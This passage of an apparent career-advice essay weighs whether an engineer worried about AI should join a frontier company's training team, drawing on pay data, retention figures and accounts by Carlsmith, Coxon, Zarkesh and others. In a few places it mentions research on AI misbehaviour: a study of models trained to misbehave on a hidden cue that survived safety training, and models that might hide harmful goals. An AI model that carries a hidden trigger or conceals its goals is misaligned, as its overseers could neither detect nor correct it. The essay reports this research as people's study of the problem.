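Staff may also be losing their power. Marks thinks the case for joining a company to gain political leverage is "currently weak", partly because employees will matter less as AI does more of the research. If Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are right, this could happen before Hanna has worked at a company long enough for anyone to listen to her.

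Marks also thinks better evidence about the risks would help more at Anthropic than extra pressure, because its leaders have generally responded well to good arguments, or at least given Marks that impression. Many of its capabilities staff already care about safety, so one more would add little. But a commenter on *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* guessed that Anthropic's leaders thought the risk from misaligned AI was about a fifth as large as the commenter did, while much of the alignment team held views closer to the commenter's. If so, years of working alongside worried researchers haven't closed the gap between the two groups.

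Marks thinks speeding up a favoured company is very unlikely to be the best option for people who want to improve the world. Marks suggests joining the companies' safety teams, or outside groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Marks works at a frontier company and has no obvious reason to talk people out of jobs like Hanna's, so this advice deserves some weight. The nonprofit that wants to hire Hanna does the same kind of work as METR.

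Hanna's sum doesn't count influence separately, and if she added it, she could easily overestimate it. When she allowed for staying on the training team after a failed move, her total was −0.2. A 1 in 50 chance of winning a change worth ten years of her work at the nonprofit would bring the total back to zero, and nobody could show that 1 in 50 was wrong. The record suggests that her chance is lower than that for any change that would cost the company a lot. As one engineer among many, she might get a training run stopped for a day to check something worrying, but she would probably need the support of thousands of colleagues, or of the chief executive, to get one cancelled.

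## What the job adds to a later career

Hanna probably wouldn't have much influence in the training job, so the case for it depends on what it would let her do afterwards. In her calculation, she assumed that three years there would make her three times as useful as she would be at the nonprofit. With her other guesses unchanged, the job breaks even only if she becomes about 2.4 times as useful.

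Todd's example of worthwhile training was a year that makes someone 20% more productive. Three such years would make Hanna about 1.7 times as useful, and her total would be about −2.3. Todd meant the 20% only as an illustration, and the job might open up work that she couldn't otherwise do. But she needs some evidence for a multiplier as high as three.

### What 80,000 Hours' advisers thought

80,000 Hours sent an anonymous survey to 22 people, chosen partly because they disagreed, and 11 answered. The survey is therefore better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is. By a rough count, five thought that at least some people worried about AI should take roles that advance capabilities, three were firmly against, and three said it depended on the work. The answers were written between December 2021, when a conference that one respondent mentions took place, and June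 2023, when 80,000 Hours used them in its career review.

Several of the five advisers attached conditions to their advice. One supported taking such a role to learn, but only for people who kept friends who worried about AI and kept reading about the risk. The same adviser opposed joining to lobby for safety, except in a very senior role. Another thought the job was worth it for someone who could noticeably improve trust between the leading companies and the public, but that people who couldn't judge whether they were doing that should stay out of capabilities research altogether.

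The adviser who calculated that one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field made the most developed case in favour. This adviser thought the line between capabilities and safety keeps moving. Research on the inner workings of models had once seemed marginal to safety, but by then many people considered it a valuable bet. So someone who became an expert in what looked like capabilities work might later have the skills that safety research needed.

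One opponent replied, in effect, that researchers don't contribute equally. If a few very talented people produce much of the progress, dividing by 6,000 greatly understates what each of them adds. Such a person would help in two ways by choosing safety research, slowing AI progress and speeding up safety work.

Another opponent worried more about time. Suppose humanity has five years between the first AGI and a disaster, and some safety problem would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or 10 years with one. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, so they would need to have spent 10 years on the other half before AGI arrived. If capabilities work makes AGI arrive sooner than that, better-trained researchers help only if they can also work faster. This seems like the strongest objection to Hanna's plan, because preparing for safety work would use up time that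 the work needs.

The companies have grown a lot since the survey. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, put OpenAI's staff at 375 and Anthropic's at 85 in early 2023. One more person would have added about 1/460 to their combined staff, 13 times the adviser's figure. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that by August 2026 the data company Zeki was tracking 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. An average newcomer now adds a much smaller share, which supports the adviser's argument.

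But the same arithmetic is an argument for the nonprofit. Only about 600 people worked in technical safety research in 2025, so one more would increase their number by about 35 times the percentage that one more would add to Zeki's 20,900. Hanna could take that as a reason either to prepare for safety work or to start it now.

### Skills, knowledge, contacts and credentials

80,000 Hours thinks highly of the companies as places to learn, but it bases this on talking to people and hasn't measured what they learn. Hiring data offer some indirect support for this view. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm's report on technology jobs, found that hiring at 12 large technology companies was 25% below its 2019 level, while engineering hiring was down only 11%. The share of engineers who specialise in AI had grown by 39% since ChatGPT came out.

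So companies will pay for experience of building AI, but that doesn't mean the experience makes someone a better safety researcher. One of the 11 advisers warned that some jobs, such as raising money for an AI company or publicising its results, teach little that a safety organisation can use. Hanna's job is more technical, but she would mostly learn to run very large clusters, which few safety organisations have.

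Hanna's knowledge of the industry would also be narrower than an early employee's. Someone who joined Anthropic at the start of 2023 could have known everybody there. By the third quarter of 2026 it had about 5,300 employees, judging by its pay figures, so a newcomer will see only a small part of its work. Much of what Hanna learned would be confidential, and some of it would be out of date by the time she could use it.

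Contacts seem to affect people's careers a lot, though not always in the direction they planned. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two colleagues from the same project followed. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that research-minded people were leaving to set up companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". If most of Hanna's new friends train models, most of the jobs they tell her about will probably involve training models.

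The credential is harder to assess, because the company hires people who would do well anyway. In 2002 the economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger addressed a similar problem by comparing students who got into similar colleges. Those who chose a more selective college later earned about as much, on average, as those who chose a less selective one, though the more selective college did seem to help students from poorer families. A similar study here would compare people who joined a frontier company with people who turned down an offer from one. Hanna already has the offer, so some of what impresses future employers about her will be true whichever job she takes.

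Researchers may also have less to show for their time than they used to. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal reviews and was holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. Two of the three firm opponents in the 80,000 Hours survey particularly disliked companies publishing advances that others could copy, so they might welcome the change. But researchers who can't publish give their next employer less published work to judge them by.

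### Money and the pull to stay

The pay is easier to measure. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from the company's prospectus that an average employee cost it $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported that $1.5 million average for about 4,000 employees. A few huge grants can raise an average greatly, so most people at both companies may get much less. Hanna's $600,000 a year is well below both averages.

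Many employees have already sold shares. In October 2025, about 600 people at OpenAI sold shares worth $6.6 billion, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 36氪. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged $8.3 million. In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more from current and former staff, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. When Anthropic held a staff sale earlier that year, employees sold less than investors had reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because some preferred to wait until the company went public.

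Money counts as career capital if it lets Hanna take work that pays little or nothing. If she saves $300,000 and lives on $100,000 a year, she can work unpaid for three years. If she gets used to spending $200,000 a year, the same savings last 18 months, and the nonprofit's pre-tax salary of about $200,000 no longer covers her spending. One of the 11 advisers recommended that people at these companies constantly ask themselves whether they could still switch to a job more focused on doing good.

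Vesting makes the switch harder. Many technology companies give staff a new grant every year, so Hanna may still have unvested shares when her first four years end. Suppose she gets another $280,000 in shares at the end of each year, each vesting over the following four. After three years, she would have $280,000 left to vest from the original grant and $630,000 from the newer ones. Leaving then would mean giving up $910,000, even if the share price hadn't moved.

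Some people still leave these jobs. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, and TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives SignalFire's figures for other companies.

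| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still there after two years (SignalFire) | 67% | 80% | 78% |
| Research and engineering hires per departure (Zeki) | 5.7 in 2025 | 22 in 2025 | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | 97% | 152% | 27% |

The retention figures imply that about 11% of these recruits left Anthropic each year and 18% left OpenAI. SignalFire put turnover among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%, so the AI companies weren't unusually good at keeping people. Anthropic was so small in early 2023 that its 80% retention figure probably covers only about a hundred people. All these recruits joined before most of the rise in the companies' value, and someone with a large equity grant today has more reason to stay.

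### Where people go next

Hanna's plan depends on her moving to safety work, and the figures on where people go when they leave aren't encouraging. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan. The other 40% include everyone who joined a smaller company, founded one, went to a university or took a government job.

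If people kept leaving DeepMind at the rate SignalFire found, about 31% of recruits would be gone after three years. If 40% of those leavers went somewhere other than the three rivals, they would make up about 12% of all recruits, and only some of them would be doing safety work. This estimate is very rough because it combines two datasets that cover different years and kinds of staff, but it is well below the chance of moving that Hanna needs for her sum to stay positive, which is at least 34%.

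Hanna has two reasons to expect better odds. Unlike most people in these data, she plans to work on safety. The figures also don't count moves to safety within a company or to a rival's safety team, and she could make either. Anthropic's recent transfers are encouraging, but even 150 people would be less than 3% of its staff. The share was presumably higher among people who train models, and Hanna could ask her hiring manager for that number at the company she may join.

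People's reasons for moving also matter. In SignalFire's 2025 data, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. This doesn't necessarily mean they were choosing the more careful company. SignalFire's researchers expected some of the imbalance because Anthropic was the "hot new startup", and the five current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan attributed the more recent departures to money, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that hadn't yet gone public.

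Some people who leave start companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and started Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.1 billion after its first funding round. Silver was famous long before he left, so his case is weak evidence of what Hanna could do. But it shows that the skills, contacts and reputation people gain at these companies are at least as useful for building more AI as for making it safer.

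Others have gone into safety work outside the companies. After working on alignment at OpenAI, Beth Barnes founded METR and Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. But like Leung and Kokotajlo, they continued the kind of work they had done at the company, so their careers are more relevant to someone with a safety offer than to Hanna.

### Jobs that experience can rule out

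Some places Hanna might want to work later could be wary of hiring her. 80,000 Hours says that governments and independent evaluators may worry about a candidate's history at a frontier company, especially if the candidate still has a financial stake in it. US law generally forbids federal employees to work on matters that could affect companies whose shares they own, so she would probably have to sell hers before joining a government institute that tests AI models.

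Companies sometimes want this kind of independence too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can choose most of the company's directors and whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested". An employee who kept her shares couldn't easily become a trustee, although few outsiders would know the company as well.

Selling the shares would remove most of the financial conflict, but staff at a private company may have to wait to do so. In OpenAI's October 2025 sale, people could sell only shares they had held for at least two years, so someone who had just left might have had to keep a stake for a while.

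Hanna would also lose some independence as a public critic or defender. If she left and praised the company, people would ask about her shares, and if she attacked it, they might suspect a grudge. Her experience could still make her more persuasive, as Coxon's did, and a regulator may prefer someone who has seen a large training run go wrong to someone who has only read about it. The lost independence would matter little if she later wanted to join a safety team at another company, but it could rule her out of a job that requires neutrality.

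### Whether people's views change

Value drift is the hardest risk to measure. One of the 11 advisers, who generally favoured learning at AI companies, wrote that people there "tend to systematically have or develop" the view that alignment will be fairly easy. The adviser guessed that motivated reasoning and pressure to conform explained much of this. But if Hanna's future colleagues were already optimistic when they joined, she has less reason to think the job will make her optimistic too.

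People who leave complicate the comparison further. Suppose half of a company's 100 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other half put it at 10%, so the average is 20%. If 25 of the more worried employees resign, the average among those who remain falls to about 17%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Something like this probably happened at OpenAI in 2024, when about half of its AGI safety researchers left.

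Measuring drift would require asking people for their estimates when they got their offers and asking the same people again every year, including those who had left and those who had never joined. A gap between the views of insiders and outsiders at one moment, such as the one a commenter described between Anthropic's leaders and its alignment team, doesn't show whether people's views already differed when they joined or changed afterwards.

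One experiment outside AI did separate them. For *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters shares to trade for up to seven weeks before Israel's 2015 election. Those voters moved towards parties more supportive of the peace process. Because chance decided who got shares, the groups' politics can't have differed systematically beforehand. The result suggests that owning shares can change what people think about a large public question, even when the sums are small. Such a change isn't always bad, since the voters may have learned something true about what conflict costs.

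80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat worried about the risks. Another of its 11 advisers described a more gradual change. Someone joins to learn, makes friends with AI researchers, comes to admire the models, and ends up agreeing that people exaggerate the danger, without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. That last condition distinguishes drift from learning. If Hanna becomes less worried after seeing a safety method work on the newest models, she has learned something, but her friends should be more concerned if she can't say what changed her mind.

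The nonprofit could change Hanna's views too. Its staff spend their days looking for dangerous behaviour, and after three years there she might think the risk was 30% without being able to say why. Milan's views could move even further, since he rarely talks to anyone who disagrees with him. But if Hanna became more worried, she would probably still do safety work, whereas becoming less worried would remove her reason for switching.

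Her sum doesn't include that. Suppose her 50% was only the chance that a safety team would take her, and there is also a 25% chance that by 2030 she no longer wants to move. Her chance of moving then falls to 37.5%, and her total falls from +2.2 to about +0.45. If she also stayed on the training team for another three years whenever she didn't move, the total would be about −2.55.

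## What people who joined, stayed or left have written

Hanna can't know how three years at the company would change her. But other people worried about AI have faced the same choice, and a few have publicly explained what they decided and why.

### Joe Carlsmith joins Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder Karnofsky co-founded, where he wrote about how advanced AI might seek power or deceive the people training it. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. He published his reasons for the move just before he started.

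Much of what he published criticised the industry he was joining. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic itself might well cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it. He thought no company had a plan that a careful civilisation would accept. He had spent much of the year working out the best plan he knew of, which came down to being lucky or getting AI to solve the problem for us in a hurry. He didn't think benefits like better medicine justified the risk. The only justification he would accept for building superintelligence now was that someone else would build it anyway, and he noted that people who want to be involved can misuse even that one.

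He still thought joining was probably right, mostly because of the particular job. Somebody was going to decide what values to give increasingly powerful models, and his background suited him to help. He had also written about frontier AI from a distance for years and wanted to see how companies develop it. He granted that the job might do little to reduce the risk he feared most. A model that tried to wipe out humanity would probably be violating its constitution, so a better constitution might not stop it.

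Carlsmith thought Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He expected it to do more than most of the useful things a careful company at the frontier can do, and he felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he pointed out that a fair comparison would also include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also distrusted any argument that relied on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business.

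He didn't think his decision depended on this, though. By default, a new employee helps an organisation do more of what it already does, so joining a harmful one usually does harm. But he knew people who worked on safety inside institutions he considered worse than Anthropic, and he thought they were right to be there, even allowing for the chance that others who reason the same way will make the same choice. That exception could cover a philosopher working on Claude's values, but it is much harder to apply to Hanna, whose job would be to help the company do what it already does.

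Carlsmith often writes in public, so he agreed terms for his writing with Anthropic before he started. Anthropic has to approve anything he writes about his work there. He can write about anything else, including AI, without approval, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps its communications staff informed about what he plans to write on AI. He expected some informal pressure too, and said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the writing he wanted. Hanna has no public following to bargain with, but she could still ask for the same terms, and she would learn something from a refusal.

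He expected the company to influence his views, and thought it helped that he had already published most of them. He planned to keep talking to people with other perspectives, and to arrange his finances so he could comfortably leave. But he didn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might turn out to be right. He also decided to accept his shares for the time being, which some readers thought was a mistake.

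He hoped he would admit it and leave if he concluded that joining had been wrong. He thought he was more likely to leave for better work elsewhere than over the ethics of working at an AI company. He could imagine a time when Anthropic ought to drop out of the race unilaterally, and wished he were more confident that it would.

Apart from the condition about his writing, his reasons for joining don't specify what would make him resign. Three months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and nobody could tell from those reasons whether that should count as a reason to resign. His account is still better evidence than most, because he wrote it before he started working there. If he says in 2028 that the risk is only 2%, readers can ask what changed his mind. The account also shows that he took the job without believing that the danger was small or that his employer was safe. But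 it can't rule out that his interest in the work influenced his judgement of where he would be most useful.

He got to do the work he joined for. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and credited him with writing significant parts of it. It is much harder to tell whether that has made a catastrophe less likely.

### Three people who stayed

Evan Hubinger, whose work Carlsmith had given as an example of a good reason to be at Anthropic, replied publicly when Coxon resigned in September 2026. He confirmed Coxon's account of what people there believe and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly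 on track to get one.

Hubinger was the head of alignment science, describing his own department's work a few weeks before Anthropic tried to sell shares to the public. People seldom say such things to please their managers, so his statement is good evidence that he believes it and some evidence that senior staff there can speak freely. But an organisation can tolerate a critic without changing course, as the officials around George Ball did.

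"Trying its best" is a weak reason to stay, because a company can do its best and still make things worse. Hubinger's research is a better reason. In a 2024 study he led, researchers trained models to misbehave on a hidden cue and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Someone who thinks powerful AI is coming anyway could reasonably want to spend the next few years looking for failures like that. Hubinger's reasons wouldn't apply to someone whose job is to keep the training runs going.

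Marks also replied to Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Marks as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees are more concerned. This is hard to reconcile with the commenter's guess that Anthropic's leaders see much less risk than its alignment team does, though the leaders could worry more than a typical engineer and still worry less than Hubinger. When Carlsmith joined, his impression was that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical leader or the typical employee.

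On an 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Karnofsky was more specific about when he would stop if he ran an AI company, though he stressed that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic. He wouldn't pause just because a model had become very capable. If it could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he wouldn't want to be part of it. If it might be able to take over the world and might want to, but nobody could be sure, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. A pause might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on.

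This position is coherent, but it would rarely lead anyone to stop. A model with harmful goals would have strong reason to hide the signs, so most real decisions would fall into the uncertain category. The company would then have to forecast how outsiders would react to a pause. Karnofsky said he would ask his policy team, and people who know people at other companies. The policy team would work for a business that stands to lose a great deal by pausing, and some of them would own shares in it.

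### Jacob Coxon resigns

Coxon's old job is the closest match to Hanna's. He was 27 and had spent about three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, when he announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that he thought staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that staff at Anthropic understood them well but were racing anyway.

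Stanciuc thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it a sham. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding by themselves to build something like this. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

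So Coxon was mainly making a forecast, based largely on things that outsiders also knew. The shares he gave up by leaving are evidence that he meant it, but they don't make the forecast more accurate. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares start to vest after six, so he could have collected his first shares by waiting until November. He still had shares in OpenAI, which might gain if people turned against Anthropic, but he had attacked OpenAI in the same posts.

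The companies barely disputed what Coxon said. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post (paddo, 2026), Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment. Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed mostly about the danger. Coxon had suggested that reducing it might take a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote in an essay that week that slowing down didn't mean halting training.

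paddo thinks Coxon's first post spread so widely, with 169 million views in five days, because people who still worked at the companies confirmed what he said. Leike was far more senior when he left OpenAI with a similar warning in 2024, and his post got about 6 million. The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma got about 1 million when he left Anthropic in February 2026. If part of Hanna's plan is to resign loudly when the time comes, she should expect something nearer to Sharma's audience, or a much smaller one.

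Some critics attacked Coxon for his lack of experience. In *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, Osterhout (2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Even if Bremmer's figure were right, it would leave out Coxon's years at OpenAI. The objection is fairer when applied to Coxon's comments about Anthropic's culture, since a few months isn't long to get to know a company of several thousand people.

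Other critics disagree about where his fear came from. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the idea of imminent extinction preposterous and blames Coxon's work environment for his fear. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, thinks Coxon had feared AI long before he joined either company, which would mean that neither company gave him the fear. Goertzel also thinks Coxon chose his moment to go public with help from a network of people who shared his views.

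Goertzel's version would also matter to Hanna because, if it is right, Coxon was worried before he started, spent three years on pretraining and was still worried at the end. That would show that the views of people in such jobs don't always drift. But it would also make his account weak evidence of what the job reveals, because he may have seen what he already expected to see.

There is some evidence that he planned the announcement. paddo says that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Companies launch products and essays in much the same way, and a planned announcement can be honest. But this one comes from someone who has started campaigning, and Hanna should read it as she would one of Milan's speeches.

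Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, complained that Coxon hadn't said what people should do about the danger. He had suggested the temporary ban, but only a government could impose one. People who worry about AI also debated whether Coxon should have stayed and refused to do harmful work. One commenter on *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion from the same month, thought a company would rarely fire someone for this, since it wouldn't want to create a martyr, and would probably leave them sidelined and uncomfortable instead. The commenter thought current employees could protest more effectively than outsiders, but expected a loud resignation like Coxon's to work better still. Hanna couldn't refuse capabilities work for long in any case, because her job would involve almost nothing else.

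### Shaya Zarkesh and the need for untrustworthy rivals

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built infrastructure for its researchers. He left around the end of August 2026 and explained why that November in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). The letter is less angry than Coxon's posts and more useful to Hanna, because it describes how a person's reasoning can go wrong at a company full of well-meaning people.

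Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company hires people who care about the world. But if they believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and then to excuse whatever keeps it ahead. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He also mentions the safety policies Anthropic relaxed along the way.

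The case for racing depends on distrusting the competition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 30% if a rival does. Racing adds 2 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, but raises the careful company's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. That better chance lowers the risk by 4 points, a fifth of the 20-point gap between the companies, so racing is worthwhile. If the rival's risk is really 15%, the better chance lowers the risk by only 1 point, less than the 2 points racing adds. With these numbers, the case for racing fails once the careful company's staff believe the rival's risk is below 20%.

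So people who have spent years racing have a strong reason not to revise their opinion of the rival. Zarkesh says this happens to individuals as well as to the company. He had been proud of his work and found it deeply unsettling to think it might have made the world worse. He wrote that becoming less cynical about other people "means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". His colleagues were intelligent, meant well and shared many of his biases, which made those biases hard to see. Even after he began to doubt the company, he didn't see the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left.

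He had noticed some of this while he still worked at Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider story, he used to describe the company's culture as a hive mind. But he hadn't realised that its distrust of other companies might be turning important potential partners into enemies, so noticing that colleagues think alike evidently isn't enough to tell which of their shared beliefs are wrong.

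Coxon had similarly told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He had also worked at OpenAI, so he had more to compare Anthropic with than Zarkesh did. Zarkesh may have read the interview before he wrote his letter, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

The letter has weaknesses too. Zarkesh says he has had hundreds of conversations since he left, with employees of rival companies, people in AI safety and journalists. He was surprised by how much his perspective changed, and became more convinced that he was right to go. If three months among new acquaintances can change someone's views that much, the new views deserve the same suspicion as the old ones. He also has a new motive to think well of OpenAI, since his decision to leave would look worse if Anthropic's distrust proved justified.

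One of his examples shows how hard this is to judge. He calls OpenAI's decision in November to publish how well its base models predict text "a true olive branch", because companies guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. But he acknowledges that OpenAI may favour this measure of progress because the company would benefit from it. An Anthropic employee could see only that benefit in the same disclosure, and both readings would have some basis in fact.

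Carlsmith and Zarkesh disagree about whether Anthropic has been good for the world, but they weigh many of the same things. Zarkesh credits it with useful research, important precedents on safety, and real sacrifices such as delaying its next training run. He counts against it the pressure it put on OpenAI and Google, the help Chinese developers got by training their models on Claude's answers, and the harm its distrust has done to cooperation. Carlsmith gave more weight to the good a careful company could do, but he was writing a year earlier, before he had worked there. Anthropic also changed during that year, so both may have been right when they wrote.

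### Richard Ngo and the pull of prestige

Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that prestige, money and closeness to power drew him to OpenAI in 2021. He suspects that most people who joined earlier cared less about prestige than he did, but that similar feelings still warped their reasoning, and that working there warped it further.

In 2022 or 2023, for example, while Ngo was at the company, he heard Altman argue in person that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by avoiding a hardware overhang. Ngo now describes his reaction as "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman's claims at face value. He changed his mind only when he heard about Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make an overhang worse. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, and was shocked partly because he had never seriously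 considered that possibility.

Ngo's memory of a private reaction several years ago may not be accurate, but he also found a record. While writing his history, he reread an old post about how little people in AI alignment criticised the companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid that the field would alienate OpenAI. The vote can't confirm that motive, but it shows that he sided against the post at a time when he would presumably have called himself open to criticism of the companies.

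Readers tend to believe people who admit to an unflattering motive, usually rightly, but Ngo's admission also supports his current argument that motives like his corrupted much of the field. He can't know whether he would have joined OpenAI without the prestige. Even if he wanted the job for bad reasons, there may also have been good reasons to take it.

Ngo later thought he had trusted Altman too much while at OpenAI. Zarkesh came to think that he and his colleagues at Anthropic had trusted Altman too little, and IT之家 reports that Zarkesh's attitude softened after he left. Hanna can't learn from them how far to trust Altman. But both say that, while employed, they made the error that suited their employer, which is what one would expect if working for a company affects how people see its leaders and rivals.

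### How far to trust these accounts

Anyone who takes a public position then has a reason to keep defending it. Coxon would find it hard to say next year that he had overreacted. Ngo has resigned his membership of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, over Christiano's decision to join OpenAI's nonprofit board, so it would now be harder for him to conclude that Christiano was right. People who stay have the same difficulty. If Hubinger decided that Anthropic was making things worse, he would have to reconsider years of work as well as his current job.

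People who left also owe some of their audience to the job they now regret or criticise. The researcher who said this about Kokotajlo pointed out that it is partly true of Ngo as well.

The accounts aren't a fair sample of leavers either. If Anthropic averaged 4,000 employees over the past year and only 5% of them left, Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh would be three of 200 leavers. The others might have left for money, a rival, a new company or a rest.

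Some people leave without rejecting either the company or the argument for working there. Mrinank Sharma told his colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic* that much about the company had inspired him and still did, and that he was entering a period of silence. Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he said he still thought the arguments that safety work at the companies does more good than harm were correct in many cases, but had "found them uneasy to live in day to day". Such accounts get less attention than denunciations, but they may be closer to what most worried employees feel.

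One commenter on Ngo's post explained why he refuses such jobs. He said he could probably earn ten times his income in a capabilities job, but he wanted to stay alive far more than he wanted a few million dollars. He thought anyone who weighed up the money without feeling this way was probably looking for an excuse. The researcher he was answering agreed that some people can hold to this, but doubted that most could for long. In the researcher's experience, people's beliefs shift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, and they seldom decide to help kill everyone for money.

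The same researcher worried about people who manage to refuse. Some of them let fear of catastrophe overrule everything else they want, like people who avoid sex because they fear hell. The researcher thought this was unhealthy and a bad state of mind for original research. This is only one person's impression, but Milan might recognise it. He could be right about the companies and still be too frightened to notice evidence that one of them was improving.

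### The same facts, different choices

People who joined, stayed and left agree on a surprising amount. Carlsmith, Hubinger, Marks and Coxon all think AI could kill everyone and that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the month Coxon quit the industry, doesn't think the industry is on track either. Carlsmith wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone, and Coxon said something similar when he left. Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to slow the automation of AI development.

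Their agreement is weaker evidence than you might expect from their number, because many of them belong to a community that was worried about AI before they took the jobs, and they read and persuade one another. But the concern extends beyond that community. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers more widely, which Nolan cites, the typical answer was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI.

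So Hanna can't decide what to do from her estimate of one in ten alone, since people with similar estimates have joined, stayed and left. They disagree more about how far a company can trust its rivals, what a pause would achieve, and whether their own work makes a catastrophe less likely.

For Hanna, the kind of work each person did seems to matter most. Carlsmith went to Anthropic to shape Claude's values, and Hubinger and Marks lead teams that study how to make AI safe. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, and Zarkesh, who ran research infrastructure, had the jobs most like the one Hanna has been offered, and both left. Two people are a tiny sample, though, and an engineer who is happy on a training team has little reason to explain publicly why they stayed. Before she accepts, Hanna could ask the hiring manager to introduce her to an engineer who joined the training team out of worry about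 AI and is still there after three years.

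## Ways to test one's own reasoning

Hanna will have to interpret whatever an engineer on the training team tells her, and she still wants the job. This affects how much she can learn from finding the arguments for joining convincing, though it doesn't make joining wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much wanting the job can weaken a person's judgment as evidence. Suppose joining is equally likely to be right or wrong. A fair but fallible judge says "join" 80% of the time when joining is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. That judge's "join" raises the chance that joining is right from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. A judge who wants the job might say "join" 95% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. That judge's "join" raises the chance only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%.

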